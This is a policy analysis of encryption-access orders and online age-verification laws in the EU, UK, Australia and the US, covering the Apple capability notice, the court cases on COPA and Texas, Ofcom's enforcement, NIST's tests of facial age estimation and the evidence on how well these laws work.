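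The European Union has moved away from compulsory scanning. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which national authorities could order services, including encrypted ones, to detect child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's position of 2023 exempted end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed compulsory detection from its version and left scanning voluntary, though it wanted the Commission to reconsider the question later. Neither institution was therefore seeking to force encrypted services to scan when they entered negotiations.

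### The British order to Apple

The UK has a separate power with a similar name. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators who have a warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The Home Secretary must consider technical feasibility and cost, but the Act does not make feasibility a condition.

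The best-known notice concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for iCloud. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of the data its customers store there and can decrypt it for the police. If a customer turns the feature on, the keys to backups, photos and notes stay on the customer's devices, and Apple cannot decrypt that data.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to retain access to users' encrypted iCloud data. According to Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, from British users that month. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* cites a later court filing stating that the order would cover iCloud customers anywhere in the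 world. That put the British government in conflict with the United States. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) describes as reportedly limited to the UK.

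Apple had challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have brought a parallel claim. For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed, and in February 2026 the UK's information regulator accepted its refusal to answer a freedom of information request, according to ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

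Secrecy also limited what Apple could tell the US government. In a letter quoted in the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), two members of the US Congress wrote that Apple had permission to brief the Vice President and Attorney General but not Congress. On 19 November 2026 the three judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They reasoned that newspapers had already reported it from authorised government briefings, so confirmation would tell hostile states little new. They kept the contents secret and did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

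After the ruling, the government argued that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the same should apply online. It said the notice only required Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. Apple has said that it has never built a back door into its products and never will. It disputes that the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires.

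The case shows that a feasibility clause will not protect a product if the only test is whether compliance is technically possible. Apple may be unable to decrypt data without the keys, but it can always stop offering the encryption, just as any company can withdraw a product. Pistol makers likewise avoided California's microstamping requirement by not introducing new models there.

The notice therefore preserved an existing capability instead of forcing Apple to invent a new one. British police can still obtain the iCloud backups of people who might otherwise have turned the feature on, but everyone else in the country has lost the same protection against hackers. Police access is still incomplete because British users who already had the feature will have to turn it off themselves, and Apple had not set a deadline by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical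 capability notice*.

Outsiders cannot judge how much the police have gained, because the government has published neither the terms of the notice nor any results. In the 1970s the EPA held public hearings on the carmakers' claims, where catalyst suppliers could contradict them. Independent cryptographers have had no such opportunity to test what the Home Office or Apple says about this notice. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security whom Martin quotes, argues that an order that could remove encryption from millions of people should not be kept as secret as a live operation.

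### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, puts firmer limits into the statute. It gives police and intelligence agencies three ways to seek a company's help:

- A **technical assistance request** is voluntary.
- A **technical assistance notice** compels a company to use a capability it already has.
- A **technical capability notice** compels a company to build a new one, and requires the approval of both the Attorney-General and the communications minister.

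Under the Australian Act, whoever gives a compulsory notice must be satisfied that it is reasonable and proportionate, and that compliance is practicable and technically feasible. Feasibility is thus a condition in Australia, whereas in the British Act of 2016 it is only a factor to consider. Australian agencies also cannot make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or stop it from repairing one. A notice has no effect to the extent that it would do either. The ban expressly covers building any new ability to decrypt a protected system.

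The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, unless the weakness is likely to endanger the security of other people's information. A notice could therefore probably require a company to send a modified app to one suspect's phone, but could not require it to weaken the app for everybody.

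GCHQ's hidden participant is a harder case because the code that conceals the extra member might be on every customer's phone, even if the company switched it on only for suspects. Supporters could call this selective because it would affect only the suspect's conversations, but cryptographers would say that the weakness exists wherever the code does. The definition does not clearly settle this, which is awkward because the Act's supporters say this kind of access is possible.

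Under the Act, a company facing a capability notice can ask for an assessment of whether the notice would create a systemic weakness. A technical expert and a retired senior judge carry out the assessment, and the Attorney-General must consider their report but does not have to follow it. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's national security laws, recommended that an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices instead.

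According to official figures, Australian police agencies made seven requests under the Act up to June 2019 and eleven in the following year. All eighteen were voluntary, and the agencies issued no compulsory notices of either kind in that period. The public figures exclude the intelligence agencies.

Companies may have cooperated because they knew a compulsory notice could follow, or they may have agreed only to things they would have done anyway. The Act also protects companies from civil liability when they comply with a request, which may have been enough to persuade some of them. The figures do not show which of these reasons applied, because they cover the number of requests and not the evidence investigators obtained.

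## Age checks in US law since 1996

Between 1996 and 1998 the US Congress passed three laws about children on the internet, and each referred to "available technology". Two made it a crime to expose minors to certain sexual material online, with a defence for people who used available technology to keep minors out. The third required websites to make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The courts blocked the first two, partly because of the technology's limits. The third is still in force, and many websites can comply by getting consent through an exchange of emails, although the person replying may not be the parent.

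### A defence that few people could use

The Communications Decency Act (CDA) of 1996 made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" material to a minor or display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Speakers had a defence if they required a verified credit card, debit account or adult access code, or if they took "good faith, reasonable, effective, and appropriate actions" to keep minors out, including "any method which is feasible under available technology".

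An ordinary feasibility clause limits the duty itself, but this phrase was only part of a defence. The prohibition applied in full whether or not anyone could use that defence. Judge Ronald Buckwalter raised this problem when the case came before a trial court in May 1996. According to a transcript published by EPIC, a privacy group among the plaintiffs, he asked the government's lawyer, "If none are available, is that a defense?"

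The lawyer replied that methods were available. His main example was tagging, in which speakers would label adult material so that parents' software could block it. But the government's expert had proposed the label only after the law passed, and browsers did not yet recognise it. The lawyer assured the judges that the market was "poised" to supply what was missing.

In *Shea on Behalf of American Reporter v. Reno* (1996), a second court, the Southern District of New York, found that the good-faith defence depended on cooperation from software manufacturers, which the law did not require. Carmakers had needed similar help from fuel suppliers in the 1970s, but the EPA ordered those suppliers to sell unleaded petrol.

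The Supreme Court struck down the CDA's restrictions on indecent and patently offensive speech in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). It accepted the trial court's finding that nobody could reliably check ages in email, newsgroups or chat rooms. Websites could ask for a credit card, but the cost would have forced many non-commercial sites to close, and adults without cards would have lost access. The Court called the tagging defence "illusory" because a speaker's action had to be "effective", and no speaker could know whether parents had switched on the software that read the tags.

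The justices refused to rely on "unproven future technology" to save the law. The credit card defence mainly helped commercial pornographers, who already used such checks, and the government had no evidence that the checks kept minors off even their sites. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, thought that websites might one day check ages as a nightclub bouncer does, but she agreed that the Court had to judge the law by the internet of 1997.

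Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which covered only commercial websites and material "harmful to minors". The penalty was a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. Website operators had a defence if they restricted access by requiring a credit card or adult code, by accepting a digital certificate of age, or by "any other reasonable measures that are feasible under available technology". This defence was easier to satisfy than the CDA's because the measures no longer had to be "effective" and commercial sites could better afford them.

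COPA failed for a different technical reason. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five of the nine justices held that the government had not shown age checks to be better than filters, which parents could install on their own computers. Filters did not restrict other adults, and they also worked on foreign websites, which by one witness's estimate held 40% of the material. A commission that Congress had created in COPA had rated filters at 7.4 or 6.5 for effectiveness, depending on the type, compared with 5.9 for adult identification and 5.5 for credit cards.

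These ratings are fairly weak evidence. Nobody had shown the trial court how often filters blocked too much or too little, and the government lost because it had the burden of proof. The majority also worried that the technical findings were five years old, and sent the case back for new ones. After a trial, a federal court blocked COPA permanently in 2007, and the law never took effect.

The defence did not save COPA, because speakers could rely on it only after the government had prosecuted them. The majority thought many would censor themselves rather than risk prosecution. Better technology would have made the defence easier to prove, but a website would still have had to prove it in a criminal court.

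### Parental consent and "email plus"

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), also passed in 1998, made "available technology" part of the duty itself. It defines verifiable parental consent as "any reasonable effort (taking into consideration available technology)" to tell a parent what a website will do with a child's information and get the parent's permission. "Reasonable" is one of the loosest standards of effort in common use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, also requires by rule that a method be reasonably calculated to ensure that the person giving consent is the child's parent.

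The FTC's first rule, issued in 1999, set up a sliding scale. A website that disclosed children's information to others had to use one of the more reliable methods, such as a signed form, a credit card transaction or a telephone call to trained staff. A website that kept the information for its own use could rely on "email plus", which works like this:

1. The website emails the parent, usually at an address the child has supplied.
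2. The parent replies and gives consent.
3. The website takes one further step, such as sending a second email after a delay, or confirming by letter or telephone.

A child with two email addresses can complete all three steps alone. The FTC knew the method was weak and accepted it as a stopgap, but kept extending it.

| Year | What the FTC did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Allowed email plus until April 2002 | It expected secure and affordable electronic methods to be widespread by then |
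| 2002 | Extended it to April 2005 | Those methods were not yet widely available |
| 2005 | Extended it until the end of a general review | The position had not changed enough |
| 2006 | Extended it with no end date | Better methods were still not widely available at reasonable cost |
| 2011 | Proposed to abolish it | It had discouraged the development of better methods |
| 2012 | Kept it, in a revised rule that took effect in July 2013 | Many operators, especially small ones, valued a cheap and simple method |

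The original end date for email plus resembled a technology-forcing deadline, but nobody had a duty to develop a replacement. Websites that used email plus paid almost nothing to obtain consent and would have paid more if a better method had become available. Suppliers of better methods therefore had few customers among these websites, their products stayed expensive or unproven, and the FTC could say that no good alternative was available. The EPA's extensions of its clean-air deadlines had much the same effect.

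The FTC's 2011 criticism of email plus is good evidence for this explanation, because the agency had itself maintained the policy for twelve years. But email plus cannot fully explain the slow progress. Websites that disclosed children's data were never allowed to use it, so suppliers always had some market for stronger methods, and progress there was slow too. Parents may dislike showing identification so that a child can play a game. Many general websites also avoid the duty by asking for a date of birth and turning away anyone who gives an age under 13. COPPA applies to websites not directed at children only if the operator actually knows that a user is under 13, which gives these operators a reason not to find out.

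Abolishing email plus might also have led small websites to stop serving children, or to ask parents for identity documents that hackers could steal. It would have removed an incentive for websites to keep children's data to themselves, because only those that do not disclose the data may use this cheap method.

### Approving better methods

When the FTC kept email plus, it also tried to encourage alternatives. Companies could already use any method that met the general standard, but at their own risk. Under the revised rule, a company can ask the FTC to approve its method by describing it in detail and explaining why it is likely to reach the real parent. The FTC publishes the application for comment and is supposed to decide within 120 days. Industry groups that run FTC-approved compliance schemes can also accept new methods for their own members.

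The FTC approved two new methods in the twelve years before it next amended the rule. In 2013 it accepted knowledge-based authentication, proposed by the company Imperium, in which a parent answers questions that a child would struggle with, such as past addresses. In 2015 it accepted a method from the company Riyo that compares a parent's face with the photograph on an identity document. It turned down several other applications, some because they repackaged methods that the rule already allowed. In 2024 it declined to approve software that estimates from a face whether the person consenting is an adult, because it was waiting for a government evaluation of such software, but it left the applicants free to apply again.

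The FTC has approved only two methods in twelve years, perhaps partly because of how the process is designed. Approval covers a method rather than one company's product, so the applicant pays for the evidence but its competitors can use the method too. Many of the applicant's potential customers can also still use email plus for free.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) made the first major changes to the rule since 2013. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025). The amendments added the two approved methods to the rule. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) notes that a company comparing a parent's face with a document must delete the images immediately afterwards. Websites also need separate consent before disclosing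 a child's information for purposes not integral to the service, such as marketing or training AI.

The third addition was "text plus", which lets a website begin the process with a text message. It is a version of email plus, which the FTC had accepted as a temporary measure a quarter of a century earlier. Both methods are available only if the website does not disclose the child's information, according to Venable's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule Changes* (2025). Text messages are convenient for parents, but a child can supply a friend's number, so text plus has much the same weakness as email plus.

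No one knows whether parental consent has become more reliable. Websites can comply with the rule without measuring how often the person who consents is really the parent, and the rule sets no maximum error rate.

### The Texas law and the Supreme Court's change of test

State legislatures returned to regulating pornography in the 2020s. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and three years later 25 states had active age-check laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Texas passed its law, H.B. 1181, in 2023. It applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and it sets fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *Screening Speech*, a commentary on the resulting case.

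Such a website must check that each visitor is at least 18. It can accept digital identification, or use a system that relies on government-issued identification or a "commercially reasonable" method using transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records. Texas set no accuracy requirement for these methods. The law is therefore closer to a process duty than to a performance standard, and it relies on existing technology rather than trying to force new development.

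The industry's trade association sued. The lower courts disagreed about how hard a test the law had to pass, and there were three possibilities:

- Under **strict scrutiny**, which the Court applied to the CDA and COPA, the government must prove that it chose the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest.
- Under **intermediate scrutiny**, the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.
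- Under **rational-basis review**, the law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest.

The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, but the appeals court applied rational-basis review and allowed them. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), applying intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep sexual material from minors and may therefore require proof of age, so any burden on adults was incidental. The majority treated the CDA and COPA as bans on speech to adults, because the age-check defences in those laws were illusory or available only after a prosecution had begun.

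Thomas pointed out that smartphones and streaming had made pornography far easier for teenagers to reach than it was at the time of the earlier cases. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, that a website, unlike a shop assistant, "cannot look at its visitors and estimate their ages". The majority observed that many pornographic websites and other industries already used the methods Texas allowed. Adults could therefore get past the check, whereas in 1997 many speakers had no workable check to offer.

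The change in the legal test probably mattered more than the change in technology. The majority accepted that filters might be equally or more effective, which had been the main objection to COPA, but held that Texas did not have to use the least restrictive method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan supposed in her dissent that the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny. But she wanted the state to prove its case, because adults would have to give a website information about their viewing that could be sold, hacked or subpoenaed.

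Kagan's approach would also have produced better evidence of whether age checks work. In 1997 the Supreme Court criticised the government for having no proof that credit card checks kept minors out. Under *Paxton*, a state can rely on methods because they are established, without measuring how many minors get past them.

### What happened when states required checks

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) is the most detailed study of the state laws, based on browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. In nearly every state with such a law, Pornhub, the largest pornography website, blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without checks, relying on the difficulty of enforcing state law against a foreign company.

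The researchers compared devices in each state where Pornhub withdrew with devices in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before the withdrawal to eight weeks after. In simplified form:

effect = change in weekly minutes where Pornhub withdrew − change in weekly minutes elsewhere

Subtracting the second change removes national trends that would have affected both groups. Time on Pornhub fell by 0.76 minutes per device per week, or 54%. For the 25 most popular pornography websites together, the researchers divided up the time that people had spent on them before the laws:

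| What happened to the viewing time | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on websites that ignored the law | 2.29 | about 50% |
| It continued on websites that restricted access, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | about 30% |
| It moved to websites that ignored the law | 0.49 | about 10% |
| It stopped | 0.49 | about 10% |

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a device appear to be in another state or country. The researchers could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from time still spent on blocked websites. Visitors may have spent some of that time reading the notice that explained the block. The researchers also could not see private browsing, so their totals are too low, but this should not bias the comparison between states much.

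Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reached similar conclusions from Google search data. They compared each state that had a law with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of states that had no such law and had followed the same search trends. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant website were 51% lower than the comparison predicted, searches for its main non-compliant rival were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

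Searches are a less direct measure than viewing time. Google also assigns a search to the place where the device appears to be, so a Texan using a VPN may count as a Californian. The 51% fall could therefore include people who still visited the website. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem because their panel recorded where each device's owner lived. But every main effect has the same direction in both studies, so a flaw in one source of data is unlikely to explain either result.

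Neither study shows how well age checks work, because in most states the largest website to respond withdrew instead of using them, as Apple later withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. The browsing panel also contained only adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence about minors. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without.

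The viewing data also end six months before *Paxton*, and compliance may have improved after that. Websites that ignored the laws in 2024 had some reason to expect the Supreme Court to strike the laws down, and states such as Florida have since sued XVideos and XNXX.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, would prefer phones and computers to verify their user's age once and report that age to every website. This would make VPNs much less useful, since the device would report the same age wherever it appeared to be. It would also shift the work to the companies that control the devices, whereas the CDA failed to shift it to browser makers. But a website that ignores the law could also ignore the device's report, and such websites already had about half of the viewing time before the laws took effect.

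## Age checks in the United Kingdom and Australia

The British Parliament voted for age checks on pornography websites in 2017, six years before Texas did, but the government never brought them into force. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required commercial pornography websites to ensure that people under 18 could not normally reach their material. Ministers chose the British Board of Film Classification, which sets age ratings for films, to enforce it. The Act would have let the Board order internet providers to block websites that ignored the law.

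Ministers missed their first target of April 2018 and later set a date of 15 July 2019. A few weeks beforehand, they announced a further delay of about six months, because EU law required officials to notify the European Commission of the Board's guidance and they had not done so. In October 2019 the culture secretary, Nicky Morgan, told Parliament that Part 3 would not start at all. She said the government could pursue the same aim more coherently through the wider online harms law it was planning. Critics objected that age-check companies might build up records of who watched pornography, that anyone could use a VPN to appear to be abroad, and that Part 3 did not cover social media.

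Neither official reason was technical. Suppliers had products ready for the July date, and several later sued the government over the money they had spent preparing. The checks did not begin in Britain for almost six more years.

### What "highly effective" means

The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced Part 3 and has a much wider scope, covering pornography websites as well as social media services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These services must use age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age range) that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. The duty took effect in January 2025 for websites that publish their own pornography and in July 2025 for services that carry users' posts.

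Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) gives the four criteria in the regulator's guidance. In plain terms, they are:

- **Technical accuracy**: the method gives the right answer in tests.
- **Robustness**: it also works in real conditions and is hard to fool.
- **Reliability**: it gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness**: it does not work much worse for some groups than for others.

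Ofcom also lists seven methods it considers capable of being highly effective. A website can match a visitor's face to an identity document or estimate age from the face alone. It can ask for a credit card, or check with the visitor's bank or mobile phone company. It can estimate age from where someone has used an email address, or accept a digital identity service that stores proof of age for reuse. Ofcom does not consider asking visitors to declare their age capable of being highly effective.

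Ofcom's guidance sets no minimum accuracy for age-check methods. "Highly effective" is therefore not a real performance standard, even though the Act does not soften it with a feasibility clause. Ofcom wanted its guidance to suit any technology and to last. A single accuracy figure would not have worked well for both credit cards and face scans, and it could soon have gone out of date. Ofcom could have avoided both problems by setting a figure for each method and raising it as the tools improved.

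The guidance recommends precautions such as liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. It also recommends a "challenge age", similar to the rule in British shops that anyone who looks under 25 must show identification to buy alcohol. These precautions are useful, but a company can adopt them all without knowing how many children still get past the checks.

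### How software estimates age from a face

Estimating age from a face has become the most popular method. It made up 68% of the completed checks on the pornography services that Ofcom studied between July and November 2025. A typical check works like this:

1. The software finds the face in a photo or video.
2. A neural network, trained on photos of people whose ages are known, converts the image into an estimated age. It does not try to identify the person, and the company can delete the photo afterwards.
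3. The website compares the estimate with a cut-off. Anyone who falls below it has to prove their age another way.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age:

mean absolute error = sum of |estimated age − true age| ÷ number of people

An estimate three years too high adds as much to this figure as one three years too low, although only the first lets a child in. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports the false positive rate, the share of underage people whom the software places at or above the cut-off.

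The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software that developers submit voluntarily. In 2014, the most accurate program came within five years of a person's true age 67% of the time and had a mean error of 4.3 years, according to NIST. By August 2025, the best program had a mean error of 2.6 years on the same set of about six million Mexican visa photos.

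Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported further gains in results from May 2026, with errors and the gaps between demographic groups shrinking among the newest programs. In NIST's test with a cut-off of 25, the best program had a false positive rate of 1.7%.

Those gaps can be large. NIST has no direct data on ethnicity, so it uses region of birth as a substitute. The table gives the share of 17-year-olds in immigration office photos whom two leading programs, both submitted in July 2025, estimated to be 25 or older.

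| Region of birth | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.6% |

Most programs overestimate girls' ages more often than boys', though a few do the opposite. Among boys, both of these programs had their highest error rates for those born in West Africa, at 3% and 4%. A check can therefore protect boys from one region well and girls from another badly, a difference that a single average does not show.

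NIST's figures may also overstate the software's accuracy. They come mostly from official photographs, and the programs generally did worse on border-crossing pictures taken with a webcam. A teenager's selfie in a dark bedroom is probably even harder to judge. NIST did not test the programs against disguises, make-up or other attempts to fool them.

### Where to put the cut-off

Checks at 16 are harder than checks at 18, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a program's age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, which gives a mean absolute error of about 2 years. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported a similar error, 1.88 years, as the best result for ages 13 to 16 in October 2024.

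For a 14-year-old to pass a cut-off of 16, the program must overestimate by at least two years:

z = (16 − 14) ÷ 2.5 = 0.8

About 21% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about a fifth of 14-year-olds would pass. Raising the cut-off to 18 makes z 1.6, and only about 5% would. The same calculation for other ages gives:

| True age | Pass with a cut-off of 16 | Pass with a cut-off of 18 |
|---|---|---|
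| 14 | 21% | 5% |
| 15 | 34% | 12% |
| 17 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 95% | 79% |

The higher cut-off keeps out most of the younger children, but it sends about two thirds of 17-year-olds, who are entitled to use the service, to another check. Many of them will find that check difficult. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote in a letter to the British government that credit cards and email-based estimation are not available for checks at 16. A pornography website can set its cut-off at 25 because most of the adults it turns away have a bank card or driving licence. A social network with a minimum age of 16 cannot leave as wide a margin without asking a large share of its young users for documents.

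Allowing repeat attempts lets more children pass. If each attempt were independent, a 14-year-old with a 21% chance of passing would have a 51% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The true figure would be lower, because part of the error comes from the person's face and recurs on each attempt. NIST ran the programs on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina had taken daily over many years. Most programs consistently judged Kalina to be several years too old, but their estimates also jumped by a year or more from one day to the next. A child who looks old will therefore tend to pass every time, while other children may pass on a later attempt with a different expression or better light.

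### What happened in the United Kingdom

Companies deployed the checks quickly. The 32 services that Ofcom studied completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. Of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK, 41 had checks in August 2025. By the end of January 2026, 77 did, and another 7 had blocked British visitors, according to Ofcom (2026).

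By June 2026, however, only 64 of the top 100 had checks and 10 blocked British visitors, so the number that showed pornography to anyone had risen from 16 to 26 in five months. Ofcom attributes the decline in checks to services without them gaining users and climbing into the top 100. A website that introduces checks loses visitors, and some of them go to competitors without checks, just as Brown and colleagues found in the United States.

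Ofcom has better evidence about children than the American studies, because it tracked what a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds did on their own devices between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography service, and half of those children visited at least one without age checks. 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. Some kept looking, including a 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study but visited 25 different pornography services in this one.

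Five children visited pornography services in both rounds, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. This sample is far too small to generalise from, but the pattern matches the rest of the evidence. The checks seem to work on the websites that have them, but determined children can find the others through search engines. In May 2026 a third of the first-page results for general pornography searches on Google led to websites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

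VPNs seem to matter less for children than for adults. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* (2026) reported that a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used one in the previous six months. Only 5% told Ofcom they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people, though the true share is probably higher because some children will not have admitted it.

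The results outside pornography are much weaker. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who were online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the duties began. These apps estimated age from faces, but several did not use a challenge age and some did not use liveness detection. They have begun adding both since Ofcom intervened.

On social media, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties took effect. These figures depend only partly on age checks, since a platform must also recognise harmful posts and keep them out of children's feeds. But four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's study relied first on "age inference", which guesses a user's age from behaviour on the platform. In some cases, the number of users these services treated as children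 was consistently lower than Ofcom's estimate of how many children used them. People who browse without an account may explain part of the gap, but Ofcom concluded that some platforms may have missed a large share of their child users.

Ofcom found that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 used websites or apps with a minimum age of 13. The platforms were not necessarily breaking the law, because the Online Safety Act does not require them to check ages to enforce a minimum they set themselves. A company can therefore have highly effective age checks for adult content and almost none when a ten-year-old opens an account.

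Ofcom has enforced the rules on pornography fairly actively, whereas it has not used its power to order scanning. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had since introduced checks or blocked British visitors. It had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million, and the largest fine was £1.35 million, for 8579 LLC. But these investigations cover a small part of the market, as Ofcom's wider analysis drew on about 21,000 adult websites. Among the less popular of the top 200 pornography services, a quarter or fewer had checks.

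Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reported that ministers plan to bar under-16s from social media platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube from spring 2027. Ofcom promised to deliver a technical assessment of age checks at 16 by the end of October 2026. Griffiths took the preliminary view in June that these checks should be feasible, but with fewer methods available and less accuracy for users close to 16. He also wrote that the evidence from Australia did not yet show that age inference could enforce a minimum age of 16 effectively while protecting privacy.

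### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. A court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so, but children and parents face no penalty. Platforms must offer a way to prove age without government identification. The regulator, eSafety, does not expect them to check every user's age, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people without an account.

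"Reasonable steps" is a much looser standard than "highly effective", so the presence of many underage users does not by itself prove a breach. eSafety has to show that a company failed to do something it reasonably should have done.

Australia's Parliament passed the law in November 2024, before the government's Age Assurance Technology Trial had produced results. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial and examined more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers. In its final report, published about three months before the ban began, the company concluded that age checks could work in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively, though no single method suited every case.

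Some of the evidence was weaker than that conclusion suggested. ABC News had reported in June 2025 that face scans in the trial came within 18 months of the true age in only 85% of cases, and estimated some 15-year-olds to be in their twenties or thirties. With a minimum age of 16, an 18-month error is enough to admit a child of fourteen and a half. The trial also relied partly on suppliers' own descriptions of their products. It could establish that the tools existed and were ready to sell, but not how well they would work once millions of teenagers had a reason to get around them.

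Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to the first figures after the ban, in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* (2026) reported that they had removed another 310,000 by March. The 4.7 million accounts amount to more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been duplicates or out of use.

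Surveys of children are a better measure of the ban's effect than account removals. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and by March 2026 the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen by about a fifth, from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1%. The study has no comparison group, because the ban applied to the whole country at once, but there is no obvious other cause for such a sudden fall. The law did reduce the number of children with accounts, but by much less than the account removals suggest.

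eSafety (2026) found that many children had kept their accounts, opened new ones or passed the checks. Some platforms had let children repeat the same age check until they got through, and had done too little to stop them from opening new accounts, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026). Neither failure was due to missing technology. A platform can limit the number of attempts with software that it already has.

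In March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on enforcement by mid-2026. These cases matter beyond Australia because they will help establish what "reasonable steps" requires. If a platform can satisfy the duty with a check that children get past on the third attempt, other platforms have little reason to pay for a better one.

### Whether the laws improved the tools

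NIST's visa photos allow a rough comparison of the software before and after these laws, since every program was tested on the same images. The table shows some of the most accurate entries.

| Developer | Submitted | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | October 2013 | 4.27 years |
| Incode | September 2023 | 3.08 years |
| Idemia | August 2024 | 2.70 years |
| Regula | July 2025 | 2.58 years |

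The error fell by 1.69 years, and 70% of that fall (1.19 years) came before the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore cannot be a response to the British Act in force or to Australia's ban, although developers may have been preparing for them. The abandoned 2017 Act may also have encouraged some of the early work by giving suppliers a reason to expect customers. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute the improvement to a decade of research and the general progress of neural networks.

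The error fell faster afterwards, by about 0.27 years annually, compared with 0.12 in the previous decade. The false positive rate improved even more. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*, the best program in the test with a cut-off of 25 had a rate of 4.7% in May 2024, nearly three times the best rate two years later. This is what one would expect if new laws had created a market.

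But the number of programs in the test also grew, from six in May 2024 to 33 by August 2025, and the best of 33 will usually beat the best of six even if the typical program has not improved. Newer versions were not always better, since Incode's second entry, from March 2025, had a larger error on the visa photos than its first. The laws probably sped up the improvement, but nobody can separate their effect from that of general advances in neural networks.

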